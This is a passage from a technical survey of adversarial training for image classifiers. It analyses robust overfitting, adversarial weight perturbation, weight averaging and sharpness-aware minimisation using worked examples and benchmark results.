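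Memorisation could produce sharpness as a side effect. A network that fits an unusual training image through details no other image shares may need finely tuned weights, and small changes to those weights would then raise the loss on that image. Memorisation also affects confidence. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks in adversarial training come to predict both the natural and the attacked version of the same sample with high confidence. If this over-memorisation drives overfitting, sharpness should rise as well, at least by measures that grow with confidence.

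A related account concerns hard examples, the training images that are difficult for a network to fit. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) argues that networks mainly memorise these images during adversarial training, and that the images become harder to fit as the allowed perturbation grows. This fits *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), which found that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 was relatively mild at a perturbation limit of $2/255$ and more severe at larger limits, up to $8/255$. Flatness alone does not explain why robust overfitting depends on the perturbation limit.

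Stutz and colleagues came close to testing this account when they trained without attacking the images that the network already misclassified. Robust error hardly changed, from 62.8% for the baseline to 61.8%. But by the end of training, the baseline misclassified only 0.33% of the clean training images, so the change affected very few of them. An image can also be hard to fit under attack even if the network classifies the clean version correctly.

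Another explanation is noise in the labels. An attack may push an image towards another class while the network is still trained to be fully confident in the original label, so the network may memorise a label that no longer fits. The success of added label noise in the table is compatible with this explanation, because Stutz and colleagues drew new random labels for every batch and the network could not memorise them. The added noise mainly discouraged confidence in any one label, which is also desirable if the original labels are unreliable.

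*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* explains robust overfitting through the features that the network learns for different classes as training goes on. *On robust overfitting* (2023) points to the distribution of data that adversarial training induces. That distribution keeps changing, because each update to the weights also changes the attack and hence the training images.

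Finally, the network may simply need more data, which Stutz and colleagues describe as a well-known requirement of adversarial training. Their network trained with extra unlabelled images had the lowest robust error in the table, and early stopping could not improve it. This network and the one trained with AWP had almost the same robust training error (43.2% and 43.1%) and similar average-case flatness (0.32 and 0.35), yet robust test error was 5.4 percentage points lower with the extra images. The network with extra images was also flatter in the worst case, at 1.20 compared with 2.68 for AWP, but the AutoAugment network was flatter still, at 0.69, and its robust error was about the same as with AWP.

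## Training against adversarial weight perturbations

Most of the networks compared so far became flat as a by-product of some other choice, such as stopping early or distorting the training images. AWP aims at flatness directly. Wu, Xia and Wang proposed it in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, the same paper that linked a flat robust loss to a small robust generalization gap. They start from the robust loss and add its sharpness, $L_{\mathrm{rob}}(w+v) - L_{\mathrm{rob}}(w)$, as a penalty. The two copies of $L_{\mathrm{rob}}(w)$ cancel, so training minimises the robust loss at the worst weights near $w$:

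$$\min_w \; \max_{v} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\,w+v),\,y_i\big), \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma\,\|w_l\| \text{ for every layer } l.$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the size of the weight perturbation relative to each layer's weights. Its usual value is 0.005, or half a percent.

### How one update works

With its default settings, AWP does the following for each batch of images:

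1. It attacks each image with ten steps of PGD at the current weights $w$.
2. It computes the gradient of the average loss on the attacked images with respect to the weights. Each layer then moves uphill along its own part $g_l$ of that gradient, by the full permitted distance: $v_l = \gamma\,\|w_l\|\,g_l/\|g_l\|$.
3. It computes the gradient again at $w+v$, on the same attacked images.
4. It subtracts $v$ to return to $w$ and takes an ordinary descent step with the gradient from $w+v$.

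The attack perturbs each image separately, but the weight step changes the loss on all of them, so it follows the gradient of the average loss.

Suppose a linear classifier has weights $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and is trained with the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$. The batch contains $x_1 = (1, 0)$ with label $+1$ and $x_2 = (0,-1)$ with label $-1$. Let $\varepsilon = \gamma = 0.1$ and let the learning rate be 1. These values are all larger than usual to make the changes visible.

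The attack subtracts 0.1 from both coordinates of $x_1$ and adds 0.1 to both coordinates of $x_2$, which raises the average loss from 0.404 to 0.453. The gradient with respect to the weights is now $(-0.157, -0.134)$. Since $\|w\| = 1$, the weight step has length 0.1 in that direction, so $v = (-0.076, -0.065)$. This batch step lowers both weights, whereas the worst step for $x_1$ alone would lower the first weight and raise the second, and the worst step for $x_2$ alone would do the reverse.

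At $w+v = (0.524, 0.735)$ the average loss is 0.474 and the gradient is $(-0.163, -0.138)$. Applying this gradient to the original weights gives $(0.763, 0.938)$. Ordinary adversarial training would use the gradient at $w$ and give $(0.757, 0.934)$. The difference is small because this classifier's loss has low curvature. In general, the gradient at $w+v$ is about $\nabla L_{\mathrm{rob}}(w) + Hv$, so AWP differs most from ordinary adversarial training where the curvature is high.

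The loss itself changes, to first order, by

$$L_{\mathrm{rob}}(w+v) - L_{\mathrm{rob}}(w) \approx \gamma\sum_l \|w_l\|\,\|g_l\|.$$

AWP therefore mainly penalises the slope of the loss on each batch. It penalises curvature directly only through the second-order term.

AWP's default algorithm takes two shortcuts. It finds a new $v$ for each batch, although flatness over the training set concerns a single $v$ for all images. It also attacks the images at $w$, then reuses them to compute the loss at $w+v$. Wu, Xia and Wang criticised earlier plots for reusing images this way, but AWP changes the weights much less than the plots did. When they alternated between attacking the images and perturbing the weights two or three times per update, robustness improved only a little.

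The shortcuts keep AWP's added computation small. Ordinary adversarial training with ten PGD steps needs eleven forward and backward passes per update, ten for the attack and one for the weights. AWP adds one more pass, and the measured increase in training time was about 8%.

### The PAC-Bayes argument

Wu, Xia and Wang also offer a theoretical reason why AWP should help, from the PAC-Bayes theory of generalization. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a classifier whose weights are drawn at random around $w$. They charge for the distance between this distribution and a "prior" distribution chosen without looking at the training data. Let $R$ be the robust error on new data, $\hat R$ the robust error on the $n$ training images, and $u$ a random Gaussian perturbation of the weights. With probability at least $1-q$ over the choice of training set,

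$$\mathbb{E}_u[R(w+u)] \;\le\; \hat R(w) + \Big\{\mathbb{E}_u[\hat R(w+u)] - \hat R(w)\Big\} + 4\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathrm{KL} + \ln\frac{2n}{q}\Big)}.$$

The term in braces is the average-case sharpness of the robust error. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures distance from the prior. If the perturbation and the prior both have a standard deviation of $\alpha\|w\|$ in every direction, and the prior is centred on zero, then $\mathrm{KL} = 1/(2\alpha^2)$. (The paper prints $1/(2\alpha)$.) This is constant for a fixed $\alpha$, so only the training error and the sharpness term depend on what the network learned. An average cannot exceed a maximum, so Wu, Xia and Wang conclude that AWP controls the bound by lowering worst-case sharpness.

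The last step works only if the maximum covers perturbations as large as the random ones. A Gaussian perturbation $u$ of $d$ weights typically has length $\alpha\|w\|\sqrt d$. For a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, the square-root term falls below 1, the largest possible error, only if $\alpha$ is at least about 0.0127. At that value, $u$ is about 42 times as long as $w$, whereas AWP searches up to 0.005 times the length of $w$. Shrinking the random perturbation to AWP's length would raise the square-root term to about 8,400, so the bound is uninformative at the scale where AWP operates.

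The argument also doesn't explain why the direction should be adversarial. The bound averages over random perturbations, so it would justify training with random perturbations more directly than training with the worst one. But in the experiments, random perturbations the same size as AWP's had almost no effect.

### Results

The first set of experiments trained a PreAct ResNet-18 for 200 epochs, with and without AWP, and tested it against a 20-step PGD attack. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy, and "last" is the one at the end of training.

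| Data set and limit | Adversarial training, best | With AWP, best | Adversarial training, last | With AWP, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 53.4 | 59.1 | 44.5 | 55.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 52.8 | 55.4 | 44.4 | 54.7 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 27.2 | 30.7 | 20.8 | 30.3 |
| SVHN, Euclidean, 128/255 | 66.9 | 72.6 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean, 128/255 | 69.2 | 72.7 | 65.9 | 72.1 |
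| CIFAR-100, Euclidean, 128/255 | 41.3 | 45.6 | 35.3 | 44.7 |

In most rows the gain is much larger at the last checkpoint than at the best, because AWP removes most of the robust overfitting. The gain at the best checkpoint, 2.6 to 5.8 points, is the fairer measure, since anyone can avoid the late decline by stopping early. The spread between runs was at most 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10 under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, AWP lowered clean accuracy at the best checkpoint from 85.6% to 82.0%. Under the Euclidean limit, clean accuracy rose slightly.

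Wu, Xia and Wang then added AWP to five training methods on larger WideResNets and also tested them with AutoAttack. MART is a variant of adversarial training that emphasizes misclassified images. "Pre-training" starts from a network trained on additional data, and RST applies TRADES to unlabelled images after an ordinary network predicts their labels. All results are for the best checkpoint on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

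| Base method | 20-step PGD, without AWP | 20-step PGD, with AWP | AutoAttack, without AWP | AutoAttack, with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 56.1 | 58.1 | 52.6 | 54.0 |
| TRADES | 56.3 | 59.3 | 53.1 | 56.2 |
| MART | 58.6 | 60.7 | 51.1 | 54.2 |
| Pre-training | 57.4 | 61.4 | 54.9 | 57.4 |
| RST | 62.6 | 63.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 |

AWP helped against AutoAttack in every row, so its benefit does not come from making PGD fail. But the gain was only 1.4 points for plain adversarial training and half a point for RST, whose extra images already reduce overfitting. The AutoAttack comparison is also less controlled than the PGD one, because the paper takes its baseline figures from a public leaderboard, and those networks may differ from their AWP counterparts in more than the weight perturbation.

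### The size and direction of the perturbation

On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, AWP clearly helped for $\gamma$ between 0.001 and 0.005, both with plain adversarial training and with TRADES. Larger values flattened the plotted loss landscape and narrowed the gap between training and test robustness. At $\gamma = 0.02$ the landscape was flattest and the gap smallest, but robust accuracy had fallen on both training and test images. Using five or ten gradient steps instead of one to find $v$ made almost no difference.

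Work on ordinary networks suggests a possible reason why a large $\gamma$ does harm. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* tracked gradients during training with random and adversarial weight perturbations and found that both kept the gradient smaller than ordinary SGD did. Strong adversarial perturbations quickly steered training into a region that was flat because the network had learned little, and the small gradients there stalled training before the loss was low.

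Random perturbations had to be far larger to have any effect. In a space of 11 million weights, a random direction has about 0.03% of its length along the gradient. Wu, Xia and Wang tried random perturbations with $\gamma$ from 0.0001 to 2. These barely changed test robustness up to $\gamma = 0.3$ and lowered it from 0.6. At $\gamma = 1$, where the random perturbation is as long as the weights themselves, the plotted landscape was about as flat as with AWP at 0.005, but test robustness was lower because such large perturbations prevented the network from fitting the attacked training images.

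*Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (2023) treats the weights as random and expands the training loss in a Taylor series. TRADES is the special case that keeps only the zeroth term. The paper also claims flatter minima, based on plots of the loss in weight space and input space.

### Perturbing only on images with a small loss

The images in a batch that the network fits badly largely determine AWP's weight step $v$. Under cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the correct class's score is proportional to one minus that class's probability, so it is 80 times as large for an image whose correct class has a probability of 20% as for one at 99%.

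According to Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, those are the wrong images to use. They grouped attacked training images by their loss, under what they call the Loss Stationary Condition:

$$\mathrm{LSC}[p,q] = \{x' : p \le \ell(f(x';w),y) \le q\}.$$

They then trained PreAct ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, computing the weight perturbation from only one group of images at a time. Using images with a small loss was enough to eliminate robust overfitting, while using those with a large loss did not prevent it and lowered robust accuracy.

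Yu, Han and colleagues conclude that training must stop the network from memorising attacked images that are easy to learn, while *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* blames the memorisation of hard images. Both accounts could describe the same images. A small loss late in training does not show that an image was easy, because a network also has a small loss on a hard image it has memorised.

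The Robust Weight Perturbation method sets a threshold $c_{\min}$ and computes the weight perturbation $v$ only from images whose loss is at or below it. It takes up to ten gradient steps on the weights and rescales $v$ to length $\gamma\|w\|$ after each one. An image drops out of the calculation when the perturbation raises its loss above the threshold, and the procedure stops early if no images are left. The final weight update still uses the whole batch. Early in training, most losses exceed the threshold, so the weights are hardly perturbed.

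The threshold is higher than the phrase "small loss" suggests. For CIFAR-10 it is 1.7, which means a probability of 18% for the correct class, compared with 10% for a uniform guess. For CIFAR-100 it is 4.0, which means 1.8%, compared with 1%. The method therefore excludes only images on which the network does at best slightly better than guessing. For all other images, it is meant to raise the loss to at least the threshold before each update, which makes it harder for training to bring the loss close to zero.

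With the PreAct ResNet-18 and 20-step PGD, Robust Weight Perturbation raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.5% with AWP to 58.6%, and the final robust accuracy from 54.6% to 58.0%. The best accuracy rose from 59.5% to 61.2% on SVHN, but only from 30.9% to 31.2% on CIFAR-100, a gain not much larger than the variation between runs.

Part of the CIFAR-10 gain may depend on the attack. On a WideResNet with plain adversarial training, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 58.6% with AWP to 62.9%, but under the Carlini–Wagner attack it rose only from 55.8% to 56.6%. That attack compares the scores of the right and wrong classes directly, whereas PGD follows the cross-entropy loss, which also depends on confidence. A training method that controls the cross-entropy loss might make PGD less effective without making the labels equally hard to change. The pattern did not hold with TRADES,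 where the gain over AWP was 2.2 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 1.3 points under PGD.

The method can also be much slower than AWP. Taking ten weight steps can add as many as ten passes to the eleven of ordinary adversarial training, which could nearly double the time per update, although fewer steps are needed when most losses are high. Yu, Han and colleagues found that robustness improved as the number of steps rose to seven, then leveled off.

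### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging costs almost nothing and does not perturb the weights at all. Alongside the network that it trains, the procedure keeps a second copy $\bar w$ and updates it after every step:

$$\bar w \leftarrow \tau\,\bar w + (1-\tau)\,w.$$

With $\tau = 0.99$, for example, $\bar w$ mostly reflects the last hundred or so updates. The average never feeds back into training, so it adds no forward or backward passes. The final network uses $\bar w$ as its weights. A related method, stochastic weight averaging, takes a plain average of several checkpoints.

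*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) tested a running average of the weights on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The averaged weights reached higher robust accuracy than the unaveraged weights and kept it for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point matters less. They also reached about 50% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD early in training.

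Many papers attribute such gains to flatness. *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* describes stochastic weight averaging as known to find much flatter solutions than SGD. Averaging can also help more simply, by lowering the loss. Near a minimum, SGD keeps the weights bouncing from side to side, and averaging cancels much of this movement, so $\bar w$ has a lower loss. It has lower curvature only if the loss in that region is not quadratic, because a quadratic has the same Hessian everywhere.

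The measurements by Stutz and colleagues fit this simpler explanation. At the end of training, their weight-averaged network had an average-case sharpness of 1.28, slightly higher than the baseline's, and a worst-case sharpness of 5.98, between those of two baseline runs. Yet with early stopping, its robust error under AutoAttack was 53.0%, which was 1.6 points below the early-stopped baseline and the lowest of any method in their summary except training with extra images. Weight averaging improves robustness with little extra computation, but these figures do not show that it leads to flatter minima.

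### Recent variants

Much of the newer work aims to make adversarial training faster. Replacing ten PGD steps with a single attack step saves most of the time, but it can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses nearly all robustness to stronger attacks while still resisting the one-step attack. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* attributes this to a dependence on "pseudo-robust shortcuts" that develops within particular layers. It proposes a layer-aware version of adversarial weight perturbation to break that dependence.

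*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) uses weight averaging against the same failure. It reports that the training loss is nearly flat along the line from the robust solution to the failed one. This flatness contributes to the failure because the weights can drift from one solution to the other with almost no change in the loss. The paper proposes resetting the network to its weight average, but only when a robustness measurement shows that a reset is needed. Constantly pulling the weights towards the average, even moderately, destroyed training because it also undid useful learning.

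*SAFE* (2026) applies AWP to brain-computer interfaces under federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant perturbs the weights locally and, as in AWP, limits the perturbation relative to each layer's norm. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) restates AWP in work on fine-tuning models that connect images with text. *GRAPE* (2026) describes AWP as a way to stabilise training within a fixed set of weights, while its own method adds new hidden units during training.

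### Does AWP work through flatness?

In Wu, Xia and Wang's experiments, the minima became flatter and the gap shrank as $\gamma$ increased, but test robustness eventually fell. Large random perturbations matched AWP's flatness but not its results. As with early stopping, flatness alone does not explain how robust the network is on test images.

The AWP network also wasn't unusually flat in adversarial weight directions, although AWP trains against directions of this kind. By the worst-case measure of Stutz and colleagues, the AutoAugment network was flatter, even though its training didn't perturb the weights. When they plotted the loss along these directions, the AWP network looked particularly sharp. One explanation is that AWP takes a single gradient step per batch, whereas their longer search can find directions that AWP never trained against.

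Comparisons with plain regularisation differ on how much AWP adds. Wu, Xia and Wang trained the PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with two weight penalties and two data augmentations. Cutout blanks out a patch of each image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. The table shows robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Method | Best (%) | Last (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.8 | 44.4 |
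| With $\ell_1$ penalty on weights | 52.0 | 48.8 |
| With $\ell_2$ penalty on weights | 51.6 | 47.4 |
| With cutout | 52.8 | 50.4 |
| With mixup | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| With AWP | 55.4 | 54.7 |

All four regularisers reduced the late decline, but only AWP clearly improved the best checkpoint. Stutz and colleagues, who used AutoAttack and a slightly different network, found a smaller advantage for AWP. With early stopping, robust error was 53.6% with AWP and 53.5% with AutoAugment, both about a point below the baseline and within the margin of error. AutoAugment distorts images more heavily than cutout or mixup, so a strong enough regulariser may work about as well as AWP.

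Yu, Han and colleagues doubt that robustness to weight changes helps against input changes at all. They varied the size of AWP's perturbation from one eighth to eight times its usual value. Small perturbations raised the best robust accuracy somewhat, and large ones lowered it considerably. They suggest that the network has limited capacity and must use some of it to resist the weight perturbation. They think AWP helps mainly because it suppresses robust overfitting. This is compatible with AWP's higher robust accuracy at the best checkpoint, since a network that does not overfit can keep improving after ordinary adversarial training peaks.

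Their results from separate loss groups also count against a simple flatness explanation. Perturbing the weights on badly fitted images made robustness worse, but it should have helped if a flat robust loss were what mattered, since those images contribute most to the loss. The results fit better with the idea that AWP limits memorisation by raising the loss on images that the network has already fitted. This would also flatten the landscape, because confident fitting and sharpness tend to increase together. Wu, Xia and Wang found smaller weights in the deeper layers of AWP networks, which could also mean lower confidence.

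To separate the two explanations, one could compare networks trained with and without AWP at the same robust training loss and average confidence. If the AWP network were still flatter and more robust on test images, flatness would be the more likely cause.

### Standing on current benchmarks

When AWP appeared, it ranked first on the AutoAttack leaderboard for CIFAR-10, both with and without additional training data. As of April 2026, RobustBench lists 98 robust models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The RST network with AWP is 33rd, with a robust accuracy of 60.0%, and the TRADES network with AWP is 56th, with 56.2%. The top model, a much larger network trained with 300 million synthetic images, reaches 73.7%. All of the top ten were trained with synthetic images or build on a network that was.

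Progress has been much slower for models trained without extra or synthetic images. The highest robust accuracy among those on the list is 58.1%, only 1.9 points above the TRADES network with AWP. Another, with the same WideResNet-34-10 architecture as that network, reaches 58.0%.

On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, AWP ranks 30th of 38 with 28.9% robust accuracy, and the leader has 42.7%. Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training combined with AWP ranks 19th with 31.2%. Without AWP, the better of that method's two entries with the same architecture has 29.3%. That entry used a slightly smaller perturbation limit of 0.031, so the comparison is not exact, but the 1.9-point difference is similar to the gains that AWP brought to other methods under AutoAttack.

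## What sharpness-aware training does for input robustness without adversarial examples

AWP perturbs the weights but also attacks every training image, so its results cannot isolate the effect of perturbing the weights. SAM is a better test because it trains only on clean images. Foret and colleagues introduced it in 2020 to improve accuracy on clean test data. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023) reported that it also makes networks harder to attack. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping team, tested SAM against stronger attacks and on more architectures.

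### The SAM update

SAM looks for weights $w$ whose clean loss stays low everywhere within a distance $\rho$:

$$\min_w \max_{\|v\|\le\rho} L(w+v).$$

Finding the exact maximum would be too expensive, so SAM usually takes a single step uphill and applies the gradient it finds there to the original weights. With a learning rate $\eta$, the update is

$$v = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w+v).$$

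SAM takes two gradient computations per update, compared with one for ordinary training and eleven for adversarial training with ten PGD steps. AWP uses the same kind of weight step on attacked images but limits its size separately for each layer, whereas SAM's $\rho$ limits the total length of the step across all weights.

| Method | What it perturbs in training | Loss | Perturbation chosen for |
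|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Inputs | Robust loss | Each example |
| AWP | Inputs and weights | Robust loss | Each example (inputs), each batch (weights) |
| SAM | Weights | Clean loss | Each batch |

Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, point out that SAM aims to lower the worst loss near the current weights $w$, but its update need not do so because it applies at $w$ a gradient computed at $w+v$. They argue that SAM works because the gradient at $w+v$ points closer to the nearby high-loss region than the gradient at $w$ does. They prove that, under a second-order approximation with positive curvature, the loss is higher along the gradient at $w+v$ than along the gradient at $w$ beyond a certain distance.

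Like AWP, SAM may do less for flatness than its name suggests. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, argue that SAM mainly penalises the slope of the loss for most of training, and that curvature matters only late, when the gradients are small. So if SAM improves robustness, a flatter minimum is only one possible reason.

### One robust feature and many weak ones

Both Wei and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues motivate their work by linking input changes to weight changes, as the first-layer identity does, but at a linear layer inside the network. If the later layers learn to tolerate the shift $Vx$ from a weight change, they may also tolerate the shift $W\delta$ from an input change. The identity's limitation also applies here, because all images share $V$. Zhang and colleagues write SAM's objective with a separate weight perturbation for each example, although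 the standard algorithm computes one per batch.

Both papers then analyse a simple classification task. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A robust feature $x_1$ equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. There are also $m$ weak features, each normally distributed with variance 1 and a small mean $\mu y$. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the sum of many predicts it well. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by more than $\mu$ can make that sum predict the wrong label more often than the right one, but a small change cannot reverse the sign of $x_1$.

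The classifier predicts the sign of $a x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{m+1}$, where the weight $a$ controls how much it relies on the robust feature. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, its accuracy is

$$u(a) = p\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m\mu+a}{\sqrt m}\right) + (1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m\mu-a}{\sqrt m}\right).$$

Ordinary training maximises $u(a)$. An attack of size $\varepsilon < \mu$ reduces the mean of each weak feature from $\mu$ to $\mu-\varepsilon$, so adversarial training maximises the same function with a smaller $\mu$. The best weights are

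$$a_{\text{std}} = \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{2\mu}, \qquad a_{\text{AT}} = \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{2(\mu-\varepsilon)}.$$

Adversarial training thus relies more on the robust feature, and its reliance grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches $\mu$.

In this model SAM perturbs only $a$, and looks for the value whose worst accuracy between $a-\rho$ and $a+\rho$ is highest. The answer depends on the slope of $u$, which is proportional to

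$$e^{-a^2/2m}\left(p\,e^{-\mu a} - (1-p)\,e^{\mu a}\right).$$

At equal distances on either side of $a_{\text{std}}$, the expression in brackets has the same size but opposite signs. The factor in front is smaller on the upper side, so accuracy falls more slowly above $a_{\text{std}}$ than below it. The safest weight is therefore slightly above $a_{\text{std}}$. SAM thus also shifts weight towards the robust feature, as the theorem states.

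Both papers estimate the new weight as $a_{\text{std}}(1+\tfrac23\rho^2)$, but their proofs use $e^{-a^2}$ where $e^{-a^2/2m}$ belongs. With the correct factor, the shift is $2m$ times smaller:

$$a_{\text{SAM}} \approx a_{\text{std}}\left(1+\frac{\rho^2}{3m}\right).$$

Suppose there are 400 weak features with $\mu = 0.1$, and the robust feature is right 95% of the time. Ordinary training gives $a = 14.7$. Adversarial training with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ doubles it to 29.4, which lowers clean accuracy from 99.2% to 98.5% and raises accuracy under attack from 94.1% to 96.0%. Solving the problem numerically shows that SAM needs $\rho \approx 36$, almost two and a half times the original weight, to reach the same $a$. The printed formula gives $\rho \approx 1.2$, but that value raises $a$ by only about 0.02.

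The effect is this small partly because all examples share the perturbation. If each example had its own, the worst one would lower every example's score by $\rho$, and the best weight would be

$$a = \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{2(\mu-\rho/m)}.$$

That is exactly the formula for adversarial training with $\varepsilon = \rho/m$, although SAM's usual algorithm does not perturb the weights separately for each example. Even in this case, SAM would need $\rho = 20$ to match $\varepsilon = 0.05$, because the attacker adds up small changes to 400 features while SAM changes a single weight.

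The model also fixes the weights of the weak features at 1. This is harmless for ordinary and adversarial training, since multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change any prediction. But SAM's perturbation has a fixed size, so it has less effect when the weights are larger. If all the weights could grow freely, SAM could approach the ordinary classifier by scaling them up, and the shift towards the robust feature would vanish. In practice, weight decay limits this growth.

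Both papers also simplify by assuming that an attack on $x_1$ has no effect because it cannot flip the sign. Such an attack does change the classifier's score, but accounting for this changes the adversarially trained weight in the example only slightly, from 29.4 to 30.8.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis does not directly apply to networks with several layers. Once corrected, it predicts such a small effect that the gains in their experiments probably have another source. A plausible source is SAM's penalty on weight gradients, which share a factor with input gradients. Smaller input gradients would help most against very small attacks, for which the loss is almost linear. The link is loose, though, because SAM penalises the average gradient of a batch, in which large gradients from individual images can cancel.

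### Accuracy under small attacks

Wei and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 for 100 epochs and attacked it with ten steps of PGD. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The two columns for adversarial training show models trained with $\ell_\infty$ limits of 1/255 and 8/255.

| Test | Standard | SAM, $\rho=0.1$ | SAM, $\rho=0.4$ | Adversarial, 1/255 | Adversarial, 8/255 |
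|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 94.6 | 95.6 | 94.7 | 93.7 | 84.2 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 1/255 | 39.6 | 45.1 | 56.1 | 86.4 | 81.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 | 8.9 | 9.4 | 15.6 | 75.5 | 78.4 |
| Euclidean, 16/255 | 76.1 | 81.0 | 84.0 | 90.5 | 82.5 |
| Euclidean, 32/255 | 51.7 | 56.3 | 64.4 | 86.4 | 80.8 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 76.9 | 78.0 | 78.7 | 73.1 | 60.4 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 1/255 | 13.6 | 19.6 | 28.3 | 60.4 | 55.1 |
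| $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 46.6 | 50.4 |
| Euclidean, 16/255 | 44.5 | 51.5 | 57.0 | 67.4 | 57.0 |
| Euclidean, 32/255 | 21.2 | 27.2 | 36.2 | 61.5 | 54.3 |

SAM improves on ordinary training in every row of the table, and a larger $\rho$ makes the network more robust. The paper suggests SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy matters most.

The case for SAM is weak on CIFAR-10, because mild adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy only slightly. With perturbations limited to a Euclidean norm of 16/255 during training, it reached 94.5% on clean images, nearly the same as SAM's 94.7%. Under the $\ell_\infty$ attack at 2/255, its accuracy was 61.7%, compared with SAM's 15.6%. The choice is harder on CIFAR-100, where the same adversarial training had 74.8% clean accuracy, almost four points below SAM, but 52.8% under attack at 1/255,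 compared with SAM's 28.3%. SAM also takes less compute than ten-step adversarial training. Training with a one-step attack would remove most of that difference, but it risks catastrophic overfitting.

Zhang and colleagues also tested robustness with AutoAttack, using a Euclidean limit of 32/255. SAM with $\rho=0.4$ scored 51.8% on CIFAR-10 and 25.4% on CIFAR-100, while adversarial training with a Euclidean limit of 128/255 scored 84.8% and 57.5%. Adding AWP to adversarial training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 86.3%. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, SAM raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 2.5% to 10.3%.

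The paper's introduction reports that SAM raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 3.4% to 25.4%, but the lower figure comes from a network trained with Adam. Ordinary SGD reached 11.4%, so the fairer gain is 14 points, not 22. On CIFAR-10, switching from Adam to SGD raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 17.8 points, and switching from SGD to SAM added another 20.1. Robustness to such small perturbations evidently depends a great deal on the optimiser, even without deliberate weight perturbation.

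The benefit was smaller on other architectures. In one comparison, SAM raised the ResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack from 31.7% to 43.6%, but a WideResNet's only from 39.6% to 42.0% and a DeiT vision transformer's from 21.3% to 24.2%. Judging by its figures, the ResNet used $\rho=0.1$, so a larger $\rho$ might have helped the other two more.

Image segmentation networks label every pixel and are usually scored on the overlap between the predicted and true regions. On the VOC2012 data set, SAM raised this score from 66.9 to as much as 68.6 on clean images, and from 37.7 to 40.4 under PGD at 1/255. Adversarial training at 1/255 scored 50.2 under the same attack but only 50.8 on clean images. SAM also made DistilBERT, a small language model, more robust to attacks when classifying film reviews. The success rate of one word-replacement attack fell from 22.7% to 17.1%, and another's fell from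 84.1% to 74.5%, with clean accuracy almost unchanged.

### What remains at 8/255

None of these papers tests SAM at the standard limit of 8/255, with AutoAttack or any other attack. Accuracy under attack can't be higher at 8/255 than at 2/255, because an attacker with the larger limit can still use every smaller perturbation. SAM with $\rho=0.4$ can therefore correctly classify at most about 15.6% of CIFAR-10 images and about 6.5% of CIFAR-100 images at 8/255.

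The true figures are probably close to zero. Interpolating between the CIFAR-10 results in the table gives 50% accuracy at a perturbation of roughly 0.8/255 for an ordinary network and roughly 1.15/255 for the SAM network. SAM therefore raises the perturbation needed to reduce accuracy to 50% by about 40%, but 8/255 is still about seven times as large. When Yu and colleagues attacked an ordinary network at 8/255, its accuracy fell to zero.

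The AutoAttack results for SAM at a Euclidean limit of 32/255 can make SAM look more robust than it is. That limit allows a change of length 0.125, while an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can make a change of length 1.74, about 14 times as long.

### Real robustness or weaker gradients?

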